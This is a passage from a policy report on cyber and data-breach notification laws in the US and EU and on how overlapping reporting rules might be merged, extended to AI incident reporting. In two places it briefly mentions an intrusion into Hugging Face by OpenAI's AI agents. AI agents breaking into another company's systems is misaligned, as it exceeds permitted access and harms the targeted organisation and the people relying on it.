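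Murciano-Goroff avoided the counting problem by measuring security directly, through the age of companies' web server software. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. A web server normally sends out its software version, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, keeps a record of it. Murciano-Goroff used these records for 213,810 companies to compare those based in California with those elsewhere, before and after California's law. The law led Californian companies to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. By another of the paper's estimates, the difference was about a third of a month.

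That is a small change, but it may understate the law's effect. Many companies based elsewhere had Californian customers and so had to obey the same law, which would have narrowed the gap between the two groups. Web server software is also only one part of security. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker (2011), who found that more organisations encrypted their data in states where the law exempted losses of encrypted data. Companies seem to respond to specific incentives in these laws, including the chance to avoid having to notify anyone.

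Most people assume that publicity disciplines companies by driving customers elsewhere, according to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024). Evidence collected by Romanosky and colleagues casts doubt on this. In one study, share prices fell by only 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving over 47 million customer records, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later. Still, companies treat the laws as a financial risk. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, they held more cash after their states passed disclosure laws.

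Altogether, notification probably reduced identity theft slightly in the first few years. The evidence for a lasting benefit is weak.

### Whether companies disclose more

Breach notification laws should increase disclosure, but a company still has to notice the breach and accept that the law applies. Bisogni and Asghari estimate that known breaches rose by 11% (±12 points) after a state passed a law. They found a clearer increase, a further 28% (±12 points), where the state's Attorney General published the notices that companies sent in. As of 2019, 22 states required companies to notify the Attorney General, but only ten published the details.

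Some of that increase reflects better record-keeping, because researchers' databases can collect notices from an official website. Companies may have been sending the same number of letters all along, but people outside the company could learn about more breaches. The American AI laws keep incident reports confidential, so outsiders can't learn about incidents this way.

Investors need different information than customers do, and companies have not always disclosed it. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a voluntary disclosure, and by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack. The researchers concluded that managers withheld information about the more severe attacks.

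Part of the larger fall may have been a reaction to the concealment. Investors who learn that managers hid an attack, even a minor one, may wonder what else the managers have hidden. The comparison also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, so it can show that under-reporting happens but not its full extent.

In a 2019 follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne examined whether managers traded on attacks they had not yet disclosed. Managers were less likely to do so where state law clearly required the company to report than where the reporting threshold depended more on their judgement. California's AI law leaves developers similar room for judgement.

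Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has required listed companies to describe material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form companies use to announce important events. A company has four business days to do this after determining that an incident is material, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. Roughly, an incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, takes this definition from a Supreme Court case that did not involve computers.

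Companies initially reported too much under Item 1.05. *Lessons Learned* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that tracks the filings, describes a flurry of reports in early 2024 about incidents that the companies said had no material impact. In May 2024 SEC staff asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for material incidents and to use the voluntary Item 8.01 for others. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) suggests that companies had over-reported because they feared being second-guessed.

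The guidance seems to have worked, perhaps too well. By February 2025, 26 companies had used the mandatory item. By May 2026 the total was 29, while 50 had used the voluntary one, according to Debevoise figures in ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker* (2026). If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only three more companies used the mandatory item in 15 months. Most incidents that companies first reported voluntarily were never found to be material. Companies may have been open about incidents they didn't have to report, or they may have preferred an item that didn't require them to call an incident material.

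The SEC rule is also a rare test of adding a new reporting duty to older ones, because most of these companies already had to notify customers under state law. Bell (2026), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, found that after the rule, companies were more likely to file an 8-K and told the public about breaches much sooner. Their first filings became shorter and less specific, but they were more likely to file updates.

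Share prices reacted more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, even after Bell adjusted for the severity of the incident. Bell concludes that the rule made disclosures more informative as well as faster. That may be true for investors, who mainly want to know what an incident will cost, but the price reaction is little evidence of whether a security engineer at another company could use the information. Bell acknowledges that the stronger reaction might mean only that 8-Ks are easier for investors to find and read.

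The SEC rule also requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026) analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024 and found that their quality varied.

### Over-reporting under the GDPR

Europe's notification rule has a much lower threshold than the SEC's, and companies file many notifications under it. Authorities received an average of 443 a day in the year to 27 January 2026, or about 162,000 in total, according to the *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper compiles the survey's figures from national regulators.

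Bisogni and Asghari expected companies to report too much. European authorities did not publish the notifications they received, so a company could report a doubtful case with little harm to its reputation but risked a fine if it stayed silent. The Dutch authority alone received 20,881 notifications in 2018, while a leading American database recorded 1,244 breaches in the United States that year.

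The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Dutch one counts every notification to a regulator and the American one counts breaches that became public. The GDPR also protects more kinds of data. American laws generally apply to a name together with something like a driving licence or credit card number, whereas a European company may have to report an email sent to the wrong person.

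A comparison within Europe is fairer, since the same regulation applies in every member state. In 2019 DLA Piper data used by Bisogni and Asghari, the Netherlands had 147 notifications per 100,000 people and Germany had 31. Dutch companies probably don't lose data nearly five times as often as German ones. The figures cannot show whether many Dutch companies were reporting incidents that German ones considered too minor, or many German companies were failing to report incidents that they should have.

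Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The daily average of notifications rose slightly from 335 to 363 in the year to January 2025. DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) described this as a levelling off and suggested that companies were probably growing wary of reporting because investigations, fines and compensation claims might follow. The next year notifications rose by 22%, and DLA Piper says the cause is unclear. Its *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026) notes that authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in fines during 2025, close to the 2024 total. If fear of fines had been holding companies back, it is not obvious why they reported so many more breaches when fines had hardly changed.

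Companies may be over-reporting minor breaches and under-reporting serious ones. The model of the decision to report suggests that a company may report a misdirected email as a precaution, because doing so creates almost no legal exposure. A breach that reveals years of neglect could bring an investigation and thousands of claims, so the company may be tempted to stay silent if it thinks nobody else will find out. The American evidence fits this pattern, since early SEC filings included immaterial incidents and managers withheld some severe attacks. The pattern remains a hypothesis because notification totals do not record how serious each breach was.

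A better test would be the share of notifications that authorities close without acting, along with the time staff spend on them. NHTSA used that kind of review to conclude that reports of minor crashes rarely led to action. Such figures would also make it easier to judge EU proposals to change the notification rules.

### What investigators write down

A company can notify everyone on time without explaining how the attack worked. A notice to a customer has to include the fact that data is missing and what to do about it. Many early letters lacked even this information, and Romanosky and colleagues cite evidence that very few specified which data the company had lost. Any technical explanation is usually in a report by outside investigators, and lawyers often control what goes into it.

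*Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes how a company that suspects a breach increasingly calls a lawyer before it calls a security firm. The lawyer, who may advertise as a "breach coach", then coordinates everyone else. The same three researchers studied the lawyer's control of the response in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They interviewed people throughout the process, including company security teams, lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and insurance brokers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*).

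Companies have lawyers commission technical reports on breaches largely to gain legal privilege. In American law, attorney-client privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, and work product immunity covers material prepared for a lawsuit. A technical report that a company commissions for its own use normally has neither protection. If a lawyer commissions the same report to prepare for litigation, the company has a better chance of keeping it from the people suing.

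To improve that chance, lawyers limit what investigators put in writing. They may ask for a report without recommendations, restrict which employees can read it, or ask for no written report at all. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that lawyers "frequently undermine the long-term cybersecurity of their clients and society more broadly" (quoted in Route Fifty, *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing*, 2022). Engineers who never see the recommendations cannot carry them out, and other companies have even less to learn from.

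The Capital One case shows why lawyers are so careful. In 2019 the American bank disclosed that a hacker had obtained data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its law firm hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity company, to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, but the bank argued that it was protected because its lawyers had commissioned it for litigation.

In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report, and a district judge upheld the order the next month. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same services that the lawyers' agreement covered, and it had first paid for the work from a business budget. The magistrate judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had sued. About 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm had received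 copies, which also suggested that the report had purposes other than litigation.

Schwarcz and colleagues list the factors that courts weigh in disputes over privilege, including who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what the report contains and who else has seen it. A lawyer who reads that list will hire an unfamiliar investigator, pay from the legal budget, keep the report short and show it to as few people as possible. Each precaution strengthens the claim to privilege but makes the report less useful for preventing another breach.

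Interviews are a good way to learn how lawyers and investigators behave, but they cannot establish how many breaches resulted from thinner reports. Some interviewees also had an interest in the answer. Forensic investigators, for example, might reasonably resent a lawyer who tells them what to write. The account is still convincing because the court rulings make the incentive clear, and the people best placed to see its effects describe them.

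Companies can still discuss an incident publicly when privilege applies. Cruise published its law firm's findings about the San Francisco crash, and OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face intrusion, but both companies were already under intense public scrutiny. A developer whose incident is still unknown has much less reason to give up its legal protection, and the state AI laws, which require very little detail, do not oblige it to.

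Some lawyers have argued for a separate privilege for cybersecurity work, so that companies could protect that work without putting a lawyer in charge of it. Vaaler and Greenwood propose a federal expert body that would set technical standards and publish usable information about breaches. The two ideas could work together if the expert body received full reports in confidence and published only the lessons.

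### Separating overlap from having a mandate at all

Most of these studies compare states that had a notification law with states that did not. They estimate the effect of introducing a law, not the effect of adding an eleventh for a company that already obeys ten. A small benefit from notification, or the lack of a lasting one, is therefore not evidence of whether overlapping mandates help or do harm.

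Romanosky and colleagues tested whether a state's law had less effect once many other states had passed theirs, and found no significant difference. They also found that stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than weaker ones. Both tests could easily have missed a real difference, because the laws' overall effect on identity theft was only about 6%.

Bisogni and Asghari suggest that later laws added little because companies were already complying. The share of American companies in states with a notification law rose from about a third in 2005 to 84% in 2008. A large company that had set up a notification process for California might well use it everywhere, which political scientists call the California effect. This would explain why the estimated benefit shrank as researchers included later years. Growing indifference to the letters, which Romanosky and colleagues consider possible,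 would also explain it.

If the California effect is real, companies achieved some harmonisation themselves by following the strictest state's rule everywhere. They could do so because the state laws have similar requirements, so a letter to a customer in Ohio can look much like one to a customer in Texas. New York and Illinois made the same approach easier for AI developers when they copied California's definition of a critical safety incident. Reporting duties with different purposes are harder to combine. A notice to customers, a filing for investors and a technical report for a security agency need different contents, and a single text that meets all three legal requirements may be of little use to customers, investors or the agency.

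Vaaler and Greenwood suspect that inconsistent standards help explain why the state laws failed to reduce breaches. That is plausible, but they did not compare the states with a country that has one consistent law. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by Kesari that examines the differences in more detail, sorting the laws by whom companies must notify, who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before notice is required. Such studies can show which provisions matter, but they treat each state separately, whereas a national company is subject to all the laws at once.

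Bell's study of the SEC rule is the best evidence on the effect of an additional duty, and it supports both sides. The new duty made breaches public sooner, as supporters of multiple duties would predict. The first filings were also shorter and less specific, as critics would predict, although a four-day deadline could have had that effect even on a company with no other reports to write. Because the rule also differed from the state laws in its audience, threshold and deadline, the study cannot show what would happen if a legislature added a duty almost identical to an existing one.

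The Capital One ruling suggests that overlap can also make reports worse more directly. Each time a company gives an investigator's report to another regulator, it adds to the evidence that it commissioned the report for ordinary business reasons. Sharing a privileged document can also end its protection, because most American federal appeals courts do not let a company give it to the government and withhold it from everyone else. A company with four regulators therefore has more reason to leave detail out of the report than a company with one. But most of the pressure to do so comes from customers' lawsuits, which would continue even if Congress replaced every state notification law with a single federal one.

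Researchers could test the effect of overlap more directly by comparing organisations that suffered similar attacks but had to send different numbers of notices. Breaches at hospitals, community colleges and state agencies usually affect residents of one state, while a breach at a national retailer may affect residents of all 50. The comparison would show whether extra duties delayed the first notice, shortened the investigation or changed what investigators wrote down. The organisations would also have to be similar in other ways, such as the size of their legal teams.

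## US cyber incident reporting and the attempt to merge its rules

A company that suffers a cyberattack in the United States may have to report the attack to federal agencies and also send the breach notices that state laws require. Agencies wrote the federal reporting rules separately for banks, pipelines, hospitals, telephone companies and others. In 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to list the rules that duplicate one another and propose ways to align them. The act also created another reporting duty, which is still not in force.

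### How many rules there are

DHS delivered its study in September 2023, with contributions from 33 departments and agencies. *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study found 45 requirements in force, run by 22 agencies, and seven more under consideration. Robert Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the council behind the study, said agencies knew the requirements had become "too much of a patchwork" (Insurance Journal, 2023).

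The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a newer count in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). It identified 48 federal regulations, from 27 agencies, that require companies to report cyber incidents. This is not good evidence that reporting duties have increased since 2023, because DHS counted requirements and GAO counted regulations. GAO also searched by keyword and used its judgement to sort the results, so another team might reach a different total.

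No single company is subject to all the rules in either count. Eleven of GAO's 48 regulations concern transport, and the rules for freight railways don't apply to an airline. Another 15 concern finance, but three of those contain the same rule, which three bank regulators issued jointly in 2021 and which requires a bank to notify only its own regulator. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes maritime pipeline facilities that could fall under three reporting regimes at once, though it says the number of such facilities is unknown.

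Some companies owe several reports for a single incident. If an attack on a telephone company causes a large outage and exposes customer records, the company has to report the outage and the exposed records separately under the same federal agency's rules. A hospital group may have to tell the health department about stolen patient data and the Food and Drug Administration about an affected medical device.

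The table shows how the requirements differed and what DHS proposed, based on Simon and colleagues and on GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024).

| | What DHS found | What DHS proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious impact", "substantial loss" or "disruption"; under some rules, a possible effect is enough | One model definition, which includes incidents still under investigation but may leave out well-encrypted data |
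| Deadline | From immediately, or an hour for some energy incidents, to two months for some privacy breaches and the end of the calendar year for others | 72 hours for most incidents, with shorter limits for vital services and public safety, and longer ones for some data breaches |
| Start of the clock | Discovery, a reasonable belief, or the company's own decision that the incident is reportable | A reasonable belief |
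| Contents | From a short narrative to technical detail about the attack and its consequences | A common form, with extra modules for agencies that need them |
| Channel | Web portals, secure file transfer, email, post, fax or telephone | A study of how agencies could receive and share reports |

The AI laws in New York and Illinois use the same deadline and trigger.

DHS also recommended that agencies talk to one another before contacting a victim. Companies had complained that uncoordinated calls from officials wasted time while they were still dealing with the attack, a problem that a shared form would not solve.

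DHS could not impose its proposals on other agencies. Statutes set some definitions and deadlines, so DHS asked Congress to let agencies depart from them. It also asked Congress to let agencies collect and share common data and to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests. Hinchman (2024), a GAO director, told the Senate that the recommendations were a key initial step and that success would depend on carrying them out.

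There has been little follow-through. GAO found that by May 2026 DHS had not reported the status of its work on the recommendations. A voluntary forum of regulators had been inactive since late 2024, and the executive branch had paused related work in 2025 while it reviewed an earlier presidential memorandum.

Meanwhile, agencies keep adding reporting duties. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission adopted an incident reporting standard for undersea cables. Contractors that handle sensitive government information will soon have to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026).

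### What the 2022 Act requires

CIRCIA applies across the 16 sectors the government treats as critical infrastructure, from dams to information technology. A covered organisation must report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The report goes to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that helps organisations defend themselves. An organisation that pays a ransom to attackers who have locked its files must report the payment within 24 hours.

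Congress left CISA to define which organisations and incidents the law covers. Under the agency's 2024 proposal, the duty would apply to any organisation in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and to smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. An incident would qualify if it did any of the following:

- caused a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
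- seriously affected the safety and resilience of its operations
- disrupted its business or its ability to deliver goods or services
- gave someone unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud provider.

The report would describe the incident, the weaknesses that the attackers exploited and the organisation's response. California's AI law asks for much less.

CIRCIA places the duty to report on the victim. If the proposed rule had been in force in July 2026, Hugging Face might have had to report the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, depending on the company's size and the damage to its systems. OpenAI probably would not have had to report what its agents did. An AI law with a low enough threshold would require the developer to report too. Because the two companies know different things, a report from each would be more useful than two from the same company.

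To prevent duplicate reports, the Act exempts an organisation from reporting to CISA if another federal agency legally requires substantially similar information from it, on a substantially similar timetable, and has agreed to share the reports with CISA. But Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, point out that the proposal named no existing requirement that would qualify. An SEC filing, for example, follows a different timetable and may contain little technical detail.

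CIRCIA also requires federal agencies that receive cyber incident reports to pass them to CISA within 24 hours. This kind of information sharing made extra authorities effective in the model of the decision to report.

### How the Act protects reports

Fein and colleagues list several protections for organisations that report. Reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, reporting does not waive legal privilege, and regulators may not take enforcement action based on the contents of a report to CISA. The Act also keeps the report, and drafts and other records created solely to prepare it, out of court proceedings.

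An organisation that does not report can lose much of this protection. CISA can ask it for information and issue a subpoena if it does not answer adequately within 72 hours. CISA may then pass the subpoenaed material to the Attorney General or a regulator if it suggests grounds for enforcement or prosecution. This gives organisations a reason to report, much as Kaplow and Shavell recommend.

The privilege rule deals with part of the problem in the data breach cases. But the Act protects the report, not the underlying facts, so a court could still rule as one did against Capital One.

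Overlapping duties weaken the protections further. A regulator that receives its own report of the attack can act on that report, and a company that must describe the attack to investors cannot keep those facts confidential. The company may therefore tell CISA only as much as it is willing to put in its least protected report. During the DHS study, companies said they feared disclosure because agencies protect reports differently.

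### Why the final rule is late

CISA published its proposed reporting rule in April 2024 and had 18 months to finish it. In August 2025, two months before the deadline, it moved the target to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025). It then planned public meetings for spring 2026, but a lapse in DHS's funding delayed them until June. In a notice quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), CISA said such lapses would probably delay the rule. By July the agency was aiming for September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

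CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and no final rule is known to have been published by early December. The review can take up to 90 days, or until 30 December.

Funding lapses explain only part of the delay. Companies also objected strongly to the proposal's breadth. Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* (2026), which reprints an alert by the law firm Wiley, describes their main complaints: the rule would cover too many companies, flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, collect too much sensitive information and do too little to align with other rules. At the June meetings, CISA repeatedly asked critics for specific wording but did not commit to any changes.

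The final text is not public, as *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes, so outsiders cannot tell how much CISA has changed the rule. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

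Until the rule takes effect, CISA depends mainly on voluntary reports from companies. In November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form that describes attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. If victims use the same terms, analysts can more easily link incidents that belong to one campaign. CISA did not say whether companies will use this form under CIRCIA or have to learn another.

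### What the evidence on burden measures

Companies have complained about overlapping cyber reports far more often than anyone has measured the cost.

CISA's cost analysis of its own proposal, one of the few sources of figures, estimated that about 316,000 organisations would fall under the rule and file roughly 210,000 reports over 11 years. The agency put the cost over that period at $1.4 billion for those organisations, or about $4,400 each, and $1.2 billion for the government. It expected the largest cost to be learning what the rule required, followed by preserving data and then reporting.

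These are forecasts for CIRCIA alone, but they suggest that much of the cost of overlap falls on companies that never have an incident, because they still have to read and prepare for each new rule.

The Office of the National Cyber Director consulted the public in 2023 and received 86 responses, many from trade associations. According to GAO, the office concluded in its summary that multiple regulations can lead to conflicting guidance, redundant work and higher costs. But the consultation covered all cybersecurity regulation, including audits and technical standards, and it collected opinions rather than records of time spent on compliance.

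In 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told Congress that its members' heads of cybersecurity spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners. Incident reports probably account for a small part of that, since reportable incidents are less routine than examinations. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how much time merging the reporting rules would save.

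GAO heard from panels of 12 industry representatives in May 2025 and seven that September. Several participants said that reporting to multiple agencies left them less time to respond to incidents or strengthen their defences. This matches what critics of overlapping duties predict, but no participant appears to have quantified the lost time.

*CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises energy companies, describes a third panel held in July 2026. The panel had six members, all from organisations that had already commented on the federal rules, and GAO used "most" to mean four or more of them. Financial participants described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours once the rule takes effect, and to the SEC within four business days. Credit unions belong to their members and do not normally sell shares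 to the public, so few organisations are likely to face all three deadlines, and the example describes the financial sector as a whole better than any one company.

### Whether overlap made reports worse

The evidence supports the claim that overlapping cyber rules take up time, but it does not establish that they lead companies to report less often or less fully. No known study compares the reports of companies that must file many with those of companies that must file few.

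In the electricity industry, overlap between two reporting systems exposed a weakness in one of them. Utilities report some cyber incidents to the Department of Energy and some under a standard written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. For 2016, NERC counted no reportable cyber incidents, which might have looked like a sign of good security if the Department of Energy's form had not recorded four. The federal regulator that oversees NERC cited this gap in 2018 when it ordered a broader standard that also covers attempted attacks.

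Utilities filed only 16 reports in the broader standard's first four years, none in the most serious category, according to Ampyx. Attacks may be rare, utilities may miss them, or the standard may leave companies too much discretion. Ampyx also suggests that some utilities disclose only what the rules require because they worry about where the information will end up. That would be defensive reporting, but the suggestion rests on a consultant's experience, and utilities could have the same worry if they reported to a single agency.

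Some sectors have too few reporting requirements. GAO found 15 incident reporting regulations for finance but none specific to food and agriculture. The FBI received 1,193 ransomware complaints from critical infrastructure organisations in 2023, but GAO notes that the full extent of such attacks is probably unknown because reporting is generally voluntary. CIRCIA would fill many of these gaps even if it eliminated no duplicate reports.

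More reports will help other organisations only if CISA can read them. Its forecast implies roughly 25,000 reports a year once the rule takes effect. In 2024, CISA officials told GAO that they lacked the staff and technology to handle the expected increase, and that agencies were still sharing reports by hand. CISA planned to hire staff and build new systems.

A separate CISA programme shows what prompt warnings might achieve. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices to organisations whose systems had weaknesses that ransomware gangs commonly exploit, and 852 vulnerable devices later appeared to be fixed, though some owners would have fixed theirs without a notice. CISA found the weaknesses mostly by scanning the internet, not from incident reports, but a good report could reveal a new weakness to scan for.

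### Sharing a form without sharing a threshold

Regulators can agree on a form more easily than on what companies must report. For example, utilities can already use the Department of Energy's form to file reports under NERC's standard, even though the two have different reporting thresholds.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from major economies, has tried to align incident reporting internationally. In April 2025 it published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a common set of data fields for reporting cyberattacks and other operational failures at financial firms. The fields cover an incident from first notice to resolution. A machine-readable version could let a bank fill in several authorities' forms from one record. Each authority chooses how much of FIRE to adopt, if any, and keeps its own reporting threshold and deadline.

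No results from using FIRE are publicly known, so the expected savings remain a prediction. A common format should at least reduce accidental contradictions between reports, such as conflicting end dates, but it would not reduce the legal exposure each report creates. Because some fields are optional, two authorities could both adopt FIRE and still ask a bank for different information.

### The case against merging

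Agencies need different facts at different times because they do different jobs. A security agency needs technical details of an attack while the attackers may still be active, whereas a privacy regulator needs to know whose data they took, which can take weeks to establish. Nuclear plants must report cyber incidents within one to eight hours, so a uniform 72-hour deadline would be dangerously slow for them. DHS accepted this when it allowed shorter and longer deadlines, but each exception brings back some of the differences that merging the rules was meant to remove. The Congressional Research Service also warns that harmonisation might sacrifice the benefits of rules designed for one sector.

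A common threshold could also be as weak as the weakest one it replaces. Most of the pressure on CISA has been to narrow its rule, and the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy presents harmonisation partly as a way to reduce compliance burdens. If regulators had merged the two electricity systems around NERC's old threshold, the four incidents in 2016 would have appeared in neither. CISA's proposed threshold is broad, though, and its critics expect it to bring in too many reports. The risk would be greater if other agencies repealed their own rules in favour of CISA's and a later administration then narrowed that rule.

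A single collection point has practical risks too. Participants at CISA's meetings worried about storing details of many companies' defences and unfixed weaknesses in one place, where a hacker could find them all. GAO noted that having several reporting channels gives companies an alternative if one fails.

These objections apply more to a single threshold and a single database than to a shared form or better exchange between agencies. Companies told DHS that the government should be the one "connecting the dots", which it can do without every agency asking for the same facts. CIRCIA's exception could let a company file one report for two agencies while each agency keeps its own rules, but only if CISA starts approving other agencies' requirements as substantially similar.

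## Efforts to join up AI incident reporting

In Europe, one AI failure can fall under laws on data protection, cybersecurity, finance and medical devices as well as the AI Act. In the United States, three states have overlapping frontier AI laws. Lawmakers have four main ways to reduce duplicate reporting: exempting companies that already report elsewhere, building a shared reporting portal, copying one another's definitions, and accepting another government's rules in place of their own.

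### One failure at a bank and one at a hospital

Suppose that on a Monday in September 2028, a bank finds that its new AI system for assessing loan applications has been showing some applicants other people's financial records. The bank switches the system off, which stops all online lending. By then the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply, and the bank will count as the system's provider because it built the system for its own use.

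The same morning, a hospital finds that a new AI system for ranking scans by urgency has sent results to the wrong patients. It has also ranked one urgent case last, and that patient has suffered serious harm. The hospital suspends routine scanning. An outside company made the system, which counts as a medical device.

The bank falls under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures in finance. The hospital falls under the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity. CENTR (2026), an association of national internet domain registries, explains that NIS2 requires reports in three steps. The table is based on these assumptions: the laws stay as they are, the bank takes four hours to classify the incident as major, the manufacturer learns of the fault on the first day, and every report goes in at the deadline.

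| Deadline | Who reports to whom | Law | New information | Information asked for again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Hospital to the manufacturer, then to the AI Act authority | AI Act, alert by a user | That a serious incident has happened | None |
| 8 hours | Bank to its financial supervisor | DORA, first notice | What happened, when the bank noticed, why the incident is major | None |
| 24 hours | Hospital to the national cybersecurity team | NIS2, early warning | Whether the cause may be malicious, whether other countries may be affected | That an incident has happened |
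| 72 hours | Bank and hospital, each to the data protection authority | GDPR | Number of people and records, likely consequences for them | What happened |
| 72 hours | Hospital to the national cybersecurity team | NIS2, notification | Severity, effect on services, any traces of an attack | What happened |
| 80 hours | Bank to its financial supervisor | DORA, intermediate report | Progress of recovery, technical details | What happened, number of customers, measures taken |
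| 10 or 15 days | Manufacturer to the medical device authority | Medical device rules | The device, the patient's injury | What happened, measures taken |
| 15 days | Bank and manufacturer, each to the AI Act authority | AI Act, provider's report | The AI system's version, its link to the harm | What happened, dates, people affected, measures taken |
| About 33 days | Bank and hospital, as in their earlier reports | DORA and NIS2, final reports | Root cause; for the bank, also costs | What happened, effects, measures taken |

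The bank and the hospital each write five reports, and the manufacturer writes two. If the exposed data puts people at high risk, the bank and the hospital must also tell those people.

The bank and the hospital do not have to identify the version of the AI system in any of the reports due in the first four days, although another user of the system would need that fact most. They therefore spend those days describing the same event several times before anyone asks for the version.

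Whether the bank must file the AI Act report is debatable. Nobody was injured, so the exposure would have to count as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, which probably include data protection law.

### Exempting companies that already report elsewhere

One exemption in EU law already eliminates entire reports. A bank that reports an incident under DORA does not have to report it again under NIS2, which spares it up to three reports. The bank's supervisor must pass the details on to the cybersecurity authorities, so they should miss little information. The American CIRCIA law allows a similar exception in principle.

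The exemptions in Article 73 of the AI Act are narrower. One covers providers of AI for the Act's listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them. Another covers AI in medical devices. In both cases, the AI Act requires providers to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the other law should cover deaths, injuries, property damage and disruption of infrastructure.

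This would not reduce the number of reports the bank has to file. The exposure of personal data is the only part of its incident that might count as serious, and the exemption does not cover that kind of harm. The bank would at least be reporting to an authority it already deals with, because the AI Act normally makes the financial supervisor responsible for AI that banks use in financial services. The same supervisor could receive four reports of one fault, three under DORA and one under the AI Act.

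Under the exemption, the manufacturer reports the injured patient to the medical device authority and the misdirected results to the AI Act authority. If the same software error caused both, neither authority would necessarily see the connection. The AI Act authority would also have no records of its own on patients injured by AI devices, so it would be harder to notice a type of error that occurs both in medicine and in other fields.

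The Act does not list the laws that count as equivalent, so it is unclear who qualifies for the first exemption. In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and asked the public for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The guidance was also meant to clarify the definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) says drew broad criticism from industry for its vague or undefined terms.

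Comments on the draft guidance closed on 7 November 2025, and the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. As of early December 2026, no final version is publicly known, so companies still have only the draft. The delay does little harm for now because the high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. This start date also means that nobody has yet used the exemptions, so their results cannot be judged.

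### The single-entry point and its legal status

A single-entry point is one portal that sends a report to every authority entitled to it. The Commission proposed one for the EU in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that contained two separate laws, which are easy to confuse.

One law, in force since July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not create the portal. The European Parliament adopted it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

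The portal is in the other law, on data and cybersecurity, which is still a proposal. National governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they cannot start negotiating with Parliament until it has a position too. In December, the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest political group, the European People's Party.

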